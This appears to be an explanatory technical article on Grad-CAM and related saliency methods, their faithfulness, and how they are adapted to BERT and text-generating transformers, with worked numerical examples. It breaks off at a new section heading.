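# Grad-CAM heatmaps of text models as evidence about attention

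## What saliency maps, Grad-CAM and attention are

A saliency map scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The scores for a photograph usually appear as a heatmap over it, and those for a sentence appear as coloured words. Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, is one way to compute such a map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for convolutional networks, which are neural networks used mainly on images. According to *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), it remains the most widely used explanation technique for those networks. Researchers have since applied it to text models, where they sometimes present the coloured words as evidence about the model's "attention". In text models, "attention" is a technical term for something Grad-CAM does not compute.

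### Tokens, layers and channels

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. A transformer looks up a list of numbers for each token (512 numbers in the paper's base model) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one list per token and produces a new list for each.

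A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. They form a table with one row per token and one column, called a channel, per feature. Training determines what each channel responds to, and this is often hard to describe simply.

An image network has the same arrangement, but with a grid instead of a row of tokens. VGG-16, one of the networks in the Grad-CAM experiments, ends its convolutional part with a 14 × 14 grid, and each channel has one number per cell. Papers on images call one channel's grid of numbers a feature map.

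### Gradients and the first saliency maps

A classifier ends in one score for each possible answer, or class. The gradient of a score with respect to some value is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes very slightly. If the score is $y = x_1 x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 5, so moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises the score from 10 to 10.05. If $x_2$ were 0, the gradient would be 0, so a gradient describes the model only at one particular input. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all input values in a single backward pass, so these methods need little compute.

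Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned gradients into maps for image networks. They started from a model whose score is just a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of each weight tells how important its pixel is. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

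Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. The map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels at each pixel. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would move the score a lot.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$. The gradient is larger for $x_1$, but the entire score comes from $x_2$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 4, which are the correct contributions in this example. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recommend reserving "sensitivity" for the plain gradient and "saliency" for measures like the product. Many papers use "saliency map" for both, so readers may need to check which one a given figure shows.

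### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM is based on an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), by Bolei Zhou and colleagues. CAM needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps to one number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Multiplying a cell's activations by the same weights and adding the results gives that cell's share of the score. Other networks don't have these weights, so Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients instead and doesn't require changing or retraining the network.

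1. **Choose a class and a layer.** The user picks the score $y^c$ to explain, normally the raw score before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred raw scores for a related task, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Practice varies, though: Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, take gradients of the probability. The layer is usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues expected it to offer the best compromise between features that correspond to whole objects and information about where those objects are.

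2. **Average the gradients in each channel.** With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $Z$ for the number of cells, the channel's weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This estimates how much the channel as a whole matters to the class.

3. **Sum the channels and drop the negatives.** The map is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

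where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of the class, and thought negative cells likely to belong to other objects in the picture. The step matters a good deal. When they left it out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

4. **Enlarge and normalise.** The result is as coarse as the layer, so software stretches it to the size of the input and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

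Grad-CAM draws a map for any class the user chooses, and the rescaling discards the map's overall strength. In one of the original demonstrations, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" (the dog) about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted the correct animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. The result also means that a tidy map for a class is no evidence that the model favoured that class.

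The averaging in step 2 can also mislead. It loses nothing in networks built for CAM, which include standard ResNets and DenseNets, because a channel's gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same in every cell. In other networks, the gradient can differ between cells. Suppose a channel has two cells, both with activation 3, and the score is $2a_1 - a_2 = 3$. The gradients are 2 and −1, which average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells 1.5 and colours them alike, even though the second cell lowered the score by 3.

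Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this flaw in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before summing over channels. In the toy case, this gives 6 and −3. They proved that for convolutional networks ending in one fully connected layer (a weighted sum of all activations), HiResCAM shows exactly what each location added to the score. For networks with more layers after the convolutions, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has that guarantee. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue more generally that averaging assumes a channel matters equally everywhere, which is a poor assumption when the evidence is in one small region, such as a tumour in a scan.

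### What the original experiments tested

Most of the 2016 evidence was about locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of a map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected patch, and compared that box with ones people had drawn on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the error rates with one guess at the class and with five.

| Method | Error, one guess | Error, five guesses |
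|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Pixel gradients (Simonyan and colleagues) | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| c-MWP, a slower probabilistic method | 70.92% | 63.04% |

Grad-CAM and CAM performed about equally, though CAM did better when allowed five guesses. Grad-CAM's advantage was that it worked on the original network, whereas CAM required a modified one that made more classification errors (33.40% against 30.38%). In a "pointing game", which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the named object and lets a method reject absent objects, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

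The studies with people used a hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a sharper pixel-level map called guided backpropagation. In one study, 43 online workers saw maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and named the one each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with the hybrid and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the hybrid's accuracy was modest despite the improvement.

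In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks that had both answered correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. The more accurate network averaged 1.27 with the hybrid and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So people could pick out the better model from its maps, and Grad-CAM helped them somewhat.

Only one test compared the maps with the networks' behaviour. The researchers covered one patch at a time in 2,510 images, recorded how the score changed, and measured whether Grad-CAM ranked the patches in the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than these older methods, but its match was still weak.

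The most persuasive result may be a practical one, from a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on a new test set, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor photographs, and women in 93% of the nurse photographs. To check the hypothesis, the researchers balanced the training photographs and retrained the network, and accuracy rose to 90%.

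### Attention weights, and the other things called attention

A transformer needs some way to move information between tokens, for instance to represent "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings". It does this with attention weights. From each token's current representation a layer computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares one token's query with every token's key, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once:

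$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax term holds the attention weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the comparisons from growing too large. If a token's scaled comparisons with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention weights are always positive and add up to 1.

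The formula for attention weights does not include a class, so a classifier reading a review has the same weights whichever answer the user wants explained, whereas a Grad-CAM map changes with the class. Each word also has many attention weights rather than one. The original transformer's encoder, which reads the input, has six layers with eight parallel attention heads in each, and every head produces its own table of weights. A ten-token sentence therefore has 48 tables of 100 weights.

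The weights also mix representations rather than words. Bastings and Filippova point out that the representation at a given position may already contain information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.67 on the position of "not" in a late layer isn't necessarily a weight of 0.67 on the word itself. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can explain a prediction at all.

Much of the image literature uses "attention" more loosely. Draelos and Carin call Grad-CAM an "attention mechanism", and *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) calls Grad-CAM's output "the attention map". In both, the word refers to a gradient-based heatmap. Elsewhere it refers only to the idea that a model focuses on something, without specifying a quantity. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", and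 Selvaraju and colleagues write that a model "focuses on" the red part of a fire hydrant.

Calling a Grad-CAM heatmap "attention" did little harm while the models had no attention weights to confuse it with. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, got good Grad-CAM maps from an image-captioning model with no explicit attention mechanism. A transformer has attention weights and can also have a Grad-CAM heatmap, so anyone making a claim about its "attention" needs to name the quantity the claim is based on.

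### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output) from its plausibility (how convincing it is to people). According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same distinction for language models and adds utility (whether an explanation helps someone do a task).

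Draelos and Carin give an example that shows the difference between a map that is faithful to the network and one that looks right to a viewer. Suppose a network recognises trains by the tracks under them. A map that highlights the tracks is faithful, though a viewer may well think it highlights the wrong thing. A map that highlights the locomotive looks right, but it hides the fact that the network might classify an empty stretch of track as a train.

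Workers compared a Grad-CAM map with a HiResCAM map for each of 250 image-class pairs. In 18 of the 20 object classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object. But for this kind of network, HiResCAM provably matches the network's calculation, and Grad-CAM departed from that calculation in every class.

Compact heatmaps are no more reliable than broad ones. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a variant called Grad-CAM++ drew compact maps around the fingers, while plain Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Keeping only the highlighted region of each image reduced the network's confidence by an average of 97% with the compact maps and 54% with the broad ones, so the compact maps had left out evidence that the network was using.

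Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating how well people perform with the maps as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a text heatmap marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that look sensible and would make better decisions, even though every highlighted token was picked at random.

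## Computing a Grad-CAM map for a text model

Grad-CAM needs activations arranged by position and channel. Text models have these, but a position may represent a phrase, a word piece, or a word piece combined with information from the rest of the sentence. The user still has to turn the result into scores for words, and different reasonable ways of doing this can produce quite different heatmaps for the same sentence.

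### Convolutional text classifiers

A convolutional network for text slides filters along the sentence. A filter of size 2 covers two neighbouring words at a time and outputs one number for each pair. Larger filters do the same for longer runs of words, or n-grams. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) adapted Grad-CAM to such a network and called the result Grad-CAM-Text. Their network had 50 filters for each of the sizes 2, 3 and 4, and one of its tasks was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

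After the filters comes max pooling, which keeps each filter's largest output and throws away the others. Channel $k$ therefore contributes a single number $v_k$, which comes from a single n-gram $N_k$. Two further layers turn the 150 numbers into a raw score $y_j$ for each class $j$. Grad-CAM-Text first computes the effect of each filter on the class:

$$E_{j,k} = \max\!\left(\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial v_k},\,0\right) v_k$$

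A word's effect is then the sum over all filters whose chosen n-gram contains it:

$$E_j(w) = \sum_{k\,:\,w \in N_k} E_{j,k}$$

Suppose the sentence is "not good film", the class is "negative", and there are three relevant filters. The first picked "not good", with output 2 and gradient 0.5, so its effect is 1. The second picked "not good film", with output 1 and gradient 0.4, so its effect is 0.4. The third picked "good film", with output 1.5 and gradient −0.6. The product is −0.9, so the maximum sets its effect to 0. Adding the effects for each word gives "not" and "good" a score of 1.4 each and "film" a score of 0.4.

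Finally, Grad-CAM-Text presents the non-overlapping n-grams with the highest total word scores. Because no word can score below zero, an n-gram always scores at least as high as any shorter one inside it. Here "not good film" ranks above "not good", with 3.2 against 2.8, although "film" adds little.

Unlike the 2016 formula, the method does not average gradients over positions, because after max pooling only the n-gram with the filter's largest output affects the score. Applying the 2016 formula to the filter outputs before pooling would average that n-gram's gradient with zeros, and then colour every n-gram on which the filter had a sizeable output, including those that pooling discarded.

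The other difference is that Grad-CAM-Text drops negative gradients filter by filter, whereas the original drops negative totals at the end. With the original order, the "good film" filter would subtract 0.9 from both of its words. "Good" would fall to 0.5 and "film" to zero, so "not" would have clearly the highest score.

Every word in an n-gram also receives the filter's full effect. The "not good" filter therefore gives "not" and "good" equal credit, even if it would have responded to "good" alone. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) also uses Grad-CAM on convolutional text models, but it explains the step in one sentence that cites the vision method and does not specify the order of operations.

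### BERT classifiers and the [CLS] token

BERT is a transformer that reads a whole text at once, and researchers often train it further as a classifier. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The input starts with a special token, [CLS], and ends with another, [SEP]. Each layer outputs one row of activations per token. Treating tokens as image cells and applying Grad-CAM unchanged is a problem at the last layer, because the usual classifier computes its scores from that layer's [CLS] row alone, so the gradient at every other row is zero.

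A small example shows what averaging does when only one token has a gradient. The layer has two channels.

| Token | Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| good | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| film | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Averaging the gradients over the three tokens gives channel weights of 0.3 and 0.1. "Good" therefore has the highest Grad-CAM value, 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, even though a small change to its activations would not change the class score. HiResCAM instead multiplies gradient by activation at each token, which assigns all of the attribution to "not".

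Draelos and Carin identified the same cause in image networks. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a single weight, so the channel's contribution to the map is proportional to its activations, with all signs reversed if the weight is negative. The first channel is twice as strong at "good" as at "not", and the map has the same ratio whatever the gradients are.

The table also describes the last layer of a BERT classifier, with [CLS] in place of "not". Averaging the gradients over all tokens colours the words using the gradient from [CLS]. Averaging over the words alone gives weights of zero and a blank map. Multiplying gradients by activations at each token puts the whole score on [CLS], which is correct but gives the user no information about the words.

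Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *GradToken* that the last-layer tokens of a vision transformer that the classifier never uses are in effect untrained. They also point out that transformers allow negative activations. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight is positive, so the heatmap can highlight a word because it has a negative activation on a channel that counts against the class.

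One remedy is to change the classifier. *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection* (2022) averages the rows of all tokens and feeds the result to a linear layer, so that the older CAM method applies directly:

$$M_c(l) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(l)$$

Here $f_k(l)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at token $l$, and $w_k^c$ is the linear layer's weight for that channel and class $c$. In this classifier, as in image networks built for CAM, each channel has the same gradient at every token ($w_k^c/N$ for $N$ tokens). Averaging the gradients over tokens therefore loses no information, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same normalised map. However, the map explains only the modified classifier, which someone has to train, and not an existing [CLS] classifier.

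Another option keeps the classifier and uses the [CLS] gradient as the channel weights. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list it among the ways researchers adapt the method to models that cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. For token $i$ with activations $h_{i,k}$, the map is

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{\mathrm{CLS},k}}\, h_{i,k}\Big)$$

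A word scores highly if its activations point in the direction in which changing the [CLS] row would raise the class score. In the last layer, the classifier doesn't use the word's row, so the score measures only resemblance to that direction. Averaging the gradients over all tokens, including [CLS], gives the same map in that layer up to a constant factor, so using the [CLS] gradient alone doesn't solve the problem in the table.

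The remaining option is to use an earlier layer, where every token can still influence [CLS] through later attention. Each token then has its own gradient, and the choice of layer becomes important.

### Choosing the layer and the tensor

A transformer layer computes several tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Wall and colleagues distinguish six that could serve as inputs to Grad-CAM. The table groups the last three, which have the same shape and all come after the attention step.

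| Tensor | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention | tokens × channels | Token rows before this layer mixes them |
| Attention weights | tokens × tokens, for each head | How much each token draws on each other token |
| Output of an attention head | tokens × the head's channels | Rows that already include information from other tokens |
| Input to the feed-forward part, its output, or the whole layer's output | tokens × channels | Mixed rows after further processing |

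BERT normalises after each step instead of before it, so its first entry is the previous layer's output. In the last layer of a [CLS] classifier, this is also the only tensor with one row per token where tokens other than [CLS] have nonzero gradients, because the later tensors come after information from those tokens has reached [CLS].

The map can be computed as early as the embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. Each row there represents only its own token, and multiplying gradient by activation at each token is the gradient × input method that text researchers already use. In later layers, a row may contain information from the entire sentence.

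*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) nevertheless argues for using later layers. It relies on a survey of 150 papers on BERT, which concluded that the lower layers hold most of the information about word order, the middle layers hold most of the information about syntax, and the last layers hold the most task-specific information.

Wall and colleagues drew maps from every layer and tensor of a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, for one photograph of a terrier. Some maps covered the dog, some covered its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often produced more convincing maps than the last layer. This is weak evidence for preferring intermediate layers, because it comes from a single picture and a convincing map isn't necessarily faithful.

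### Choosing the score

The gradient must start from a single number. Hou and Castanon use the raw score of the class the model predicts. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) uses the score of the true class when there are more than two classes. Both methods select the same class when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the map for the true class shows what supported an answer the model did not give.

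Some two-class models have only one output, which is high for "positive" and low for "negative". To explain a negative prediction, the user has to reverse the sign of the score before taking gradients. Otherwise the ReLU will remove the evidence for "negative" and keep the evidence for "positive".

Taking gradients of a probability changes the question. If $p_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$, its gradient with respect to an activation $A$ is

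$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A}\Big)$$

The bracket compares the effect on class $c$ with the average effect on all classes. A word that raises every raw score equally can be highlighted in a raw-score map but not in a probability map. The probability's gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.99, the difference between the gradients of their raw scores is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Normalising the map then hides how small the gradient was.

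### Combining attention weights with gradients

Barkan and colleagues apply gradients to the attention weights themselves. Their method, Grad-SAM, uses every layer and head of BERT. For the attention matrix $A^{lm}$ of head $m$ in layer $l$, and the class score $s$, it computes

$$H^{lm} = A^{lm} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{lm}}\right), \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,\,m,\,j} H^{lm}_{ij}$$

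where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, $L$, $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of layers, heads and tokens, and $r_i$ is the score of token $i$. A token does well if other tokens draw on it and if drawing on it more would raise the class score. Such a map does contain attention weights, unlike a Grad-CAM map computed from token activations.

Grad-SAM uses a ReLU to remove negative gradients before summing the products of attention weights and gradients, because Barkan and colleagues found that many weights close to zero had negative gradients. In a 50-token sentence, BERT-base has 7,200 attention weights per token. Suppose one has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4, while a thousand others have weights of 0.01 and gradients of −0.05. The first contributes 0.2, but the others contribute −0.5 in total and outweigh it. Applying the ReLU first removes their contribution and leaves the token with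 0.2. In the researchers' tests, the version without the ReLU did worse on all four datasets. However, the ReLU also removes information about how much evidence each token gave against the class.

Anyone implementing the formula should check how the attention matrix is laid out. Barkan and colleagues read entry $(i,j)$ as the attention that token $i$ receives from token $j$. In the more common layout, row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to the others, and each row adds up to 1. With that layout, the user has to sum down the columns.

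The direction of attention can also be a choice. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which trains a separate model to score tokens, uses both the weight from [CLS] to each token and the weight from that token to [CLS]. BERT's last layer has 12 heads, so this gives 24 numbers per token. Of these, only the 12 weights from [CLS] can affect a [CLS] classifier's score.

Cheng and colleagues' derivation makes clear what a gradient on an attention weight measures. If $g_i$ is the gradient at the output of token $i$'s attention step, and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, then within one head

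$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

where row $i$ belongs to the token that draws information. The gradient is large when token $j$ supplies something that would raise the score. The product therefore takes account of the values that the attention weights multiply. Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, had criticised explanations that use attention weights alone for ignoring the size of those features. Their method combines token features, gradients and attention weights, and according to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, it keeps the sign of each token's effect.

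Multiplying a weight by its gradient has a weakness of its own. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so removing one of them makes the others grow. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, correct for this in vision-language models, which process images and text together. They estimate how much the score would fall if a head could not attend to a set $R$ of image tokens:

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}, \qquad \bar G = \sum_k A_k G_k$$

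Here $A_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $G_j$ is its gradient. Take three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gradients 2, 1 and 1. The plain product $A_jG_j$ for the first token is 1. If the model could not attend to that token, the other two would take over its share, and the score would fall by only 0.5. The formula also gives 0.5. If all three gradients were equal, moving attention between the tokens would not change the score, but the plain product would still rank them by attention weight. Text models use the same softmax, so the correction should apply to them too.

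The order of adding the heads and applying the ReLU can also change which token ranks highest. Suppose one head gives a token 0.5 and another gives it −0.4, while the same heads give a second token 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the heads before applying the ReLU gives the tokens 0.1 and 0.3, so the second ranks higher. Applying the ReLU to each head first gives them 0.5 and 0.3, so the first ranks higher. Wall and colleagues list both orders as valid versions of Grad-CAM. Wahba and colleagues keep only the heads with the largest estimated effect on the word being generated, rather than averaging all of them. For the word "sheep" in one caption, this left 71 of the model's 1,024 heads.

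### Tracing a late layer back to words

Hou and Castanon want the task-specific information in the later layers without losing the connection to words. They start with a score for each position in layer $l$:

$$\alpha_l^{c,k} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_l^k}\,h_l^k, \qquad s_l^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_l^{c,k}\Big)$$

Here $h_l^k$ is channel $k$ of the layer's output, with one number per position, and the multiplication is position by position. They call this Grad-CAM, but it does not average the gradients, so it is HiResCAM followed by a ReLU. This method gives the last column of the three-token table.

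Those scores still belong to positions in a late layer. To assign them to words, Hou and Castanon use the language-model head, the part of BERT-type models that learns during pre-training to guess hidden words. It turns a row of activations into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They keep the probabilities of tokens that occur in the input, arrange them in a matrix $\hat D_l$ with one row per input token and one column per position, and compute

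$$s_l^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \hat D_l\,\alpha_l^{c,k}\Big)$$

In the three-token example, the entire score of 1.2 is at the position of "not". Suppose the head assigns the activations there 50% to "not", 30% to "good", 5% to "film" and the rest to words outside the sentence. Multiplying 1.2 by these percentages gives decoded scores of 0.6 for "not", 0.36 for "good" and 0.06 for "film". "Good" now receives part of the score, on the assumption that its information had moved into the neighbouring position by that layer.

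The theory needs two assumptions. Pre-training trains the head to decode the last layer, and Hou and Castanon conjecture that it can also decode earlier layers because all layers use the same channels. They also assume that training the model as a classifier changes it too little to disrupt the decoding. Even if both assumptions hold, the head measures which word a row resembles, which may not be the word its information came from. If the head decodes the row for "film" mostly as "movie", and "movie" is not in the sentence, most of that row's score is lost. Repeated words share a row in $\hat D_l$, so two occurrences of "not" cannot receive separate scores.

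Anyone reproducing the method will find a small discrepancy between the equation and the paper's pseudocode. The equation sums over positions and then removes negative values, whereas the pseudocode removes negative values at each position before summing. The pseudocode also has a setting that limits credit to the highest-ranked input tokens at each position.

### Text generators

Models such as Llama and Mistral generate text one token at a time and have no [CLS] token. The score to explain is the next token's logit (its raw score), which the model computes from the last position. Each map therefore describes one generation step, and explaining a longer answer requires one map per step or some way of combining the maps.

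Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method for this case called Grad-ELLM. The attention step in layer $k$ gives the last position an output $o^{(k)} = \sum_i \lambda_i^{(k)} v_i^{(k)}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is that token's value vector. Grad-ELLM weights each channel $c$ of this output by its gradient and computes a score for each earlier token:

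$$w_c^{(k)} = \frac{\partial l_t}{\partial o^{(k)}[c]}, \qquad H_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c^{(k)}\,\lambda_i^{(k)}\,v_{ic}^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $l_t$ is the logit at step $t$. There is nothing to average over positions, because the gradient comes from the last position only. The method then adds up the maps from a chosen number of layers and normalises the result.

The derivation treats the final state at the last position as the starting embedding plus what each layer's attention adds. If the step from that state to the logit is roughly linear, each layer's attention makes a separate contribution to the logit, and the gradient gives the channel weights. The decomposition is an approximation because it leaves out the feed-forward outputs.

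With ordinary attention weights and a single head, the expression inside the ReLU would equal the attention weight times its gradient, the same product that Grad-SAM builds on. However, Huang and Chan replace the softmax with a rescaling of the query-key comparisons to run from 0 to 1, because the softmax tends to concentrate nearly all the weight on a few tokens. If the scaled comparisons for three tokens are 10, 5 and 0, the softmax gives the middle token less than 1% of the weight, while the rescaling gives it 0.5 and the top token 1. The rescaling reveals tokens similar to those the model used, which Huang and Chan see as an advantage, but the map can also strongly colour a token that contributed almost nothing to the head's output.

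The user also has to choose how many layers to include. Huang and Chan try 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and keep the best setting for each dataset and model, using the same faithfulness measures they report as results. For a new task, the user has to repeat that search or fix a number in advance. The method is quick. For a film review and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 0.32 seconds, compared with 45.2 seconds for a method that blanks out tokens and reruns the model.

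A generative model's input contains more than the text under study. For sentiment, Huang and Chan prompt the model to answer only "Positive" or "Negative", and for Llama they add the markers that open the assistant's turn. A map of the whole input can colour the label words in the instruction, so the user has to decide whether to show those tokens and, if not, whether to remove them before or after normalising.

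### From token scores to coloured words

BERT's special tokens require the same decision. Barkan and colleagues exclude [CLS], [SEP] and the padding that brings short texts up to a fixed length, arguing that these tokens cannot make good explanations. Suppose [CLS] scores 1.2 and the two words of a sentence score 0.3 and 0.1. If the colour scale includes [CLS], the stronger word gets a quarter of the full colour. If the user removes [CLS] first, that word gets the full colour, and the reader can't see that [CLS] had three quarters of the total unless the user reports that share alongside the map.

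The scores for word pieces then have to be combined into one score per word. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the word scores 0.8 by addition, 0.5 by taking the maximum, and about 0.27 by averaging. A neighbouring word with a score of 0.6 ranks below it if the scores are added, but above it with the other two methods. Addition suits methods that divide a score among tokens, since the word scores still add up to the same total, but it can favour long or rare words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

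The last step is to normalise the scores for colouring. Dividing by the largest score turns 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.67, 1 and 0.17. Subtracting the smallest score and then dividing by the range gives 0.6, 1 and 0, so the lowest-scoring word always looks irrelevant. Either method can make an almost blank map vivid, because it stretches even small differences such as rounding errors. Anyone using a late layer should therefore check the raw scores first. Normalisation also affects comparisons between maps, and therefore claims about stability.

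### How papers report these choices

Wall and colleagues examined how often researchers specify what they did. In April 2026 they searched for papers that apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers and limited the results to three large open sources of papers. They screened about 550 candidates, found 175 that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on these models, and sorted those 175 by what they cited for the method.

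| Basis given for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or related methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of the transformer version, or an explicit source for it | 26 |
| A suitable source, but no statement that the paper used its method | 18 |
| Only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced or adequately specified a distinct adaptation, and the other 13 reused one of those adaptations. Eight of the papers that reused an adaptation relied on the same vision-language paper. Of the 175 models, 165 were purely token-based, so they had no convolutional layers to use instead. Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, 23 built them into a larger method, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis.

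The missing details matter because so many maps are possible. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible ones for ViT-B/16 alone. Its 12 layers, the six tensors and the two ways of weighting channels (by the [CLS] gradient or by an average over patches) already give 144. A researcher may try several and publish the most convincing without intending to mislead anyone, but readers can't tell how many others there were.

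The audit covers vision and vision-language models, so its percentages may not hold for text papers, which don't seem to have a comparable audit. Text models very probably allow a similar variety of maps, because BERT-base also has 12 layers and offers the same kinds of tensor. Text maps require merging word pieces instead of rearranging tokens into a picture. The name "Grad-CAM" is no more precise in text research. Grad-CAM-Text drops negative gradients filter by filter, while the "Grad-CAM" of Hou and Castanon skips the averaging that distinguishes Grad-CAM from HiResCAM.

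Wall and colleagues ask authors to report the tensor, the layer, the score, how they treated special tokens and heads, and the order of averaging and summing. For a text map, authors should also report how they handled word pieces and set the colour scale. One sentence can cover all of this, for example: "We took the gradient of the predicted class's raw score with respect to the output of layer 8 of 12, multiplied it by the activations at each token, summed over channels, set negative totals to zero, removed [CLS] and [SEP], added up the scores of each word's pieces, and divided by the largest word score."

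## How heatmaps are used to argue that attention is context-aware or stable

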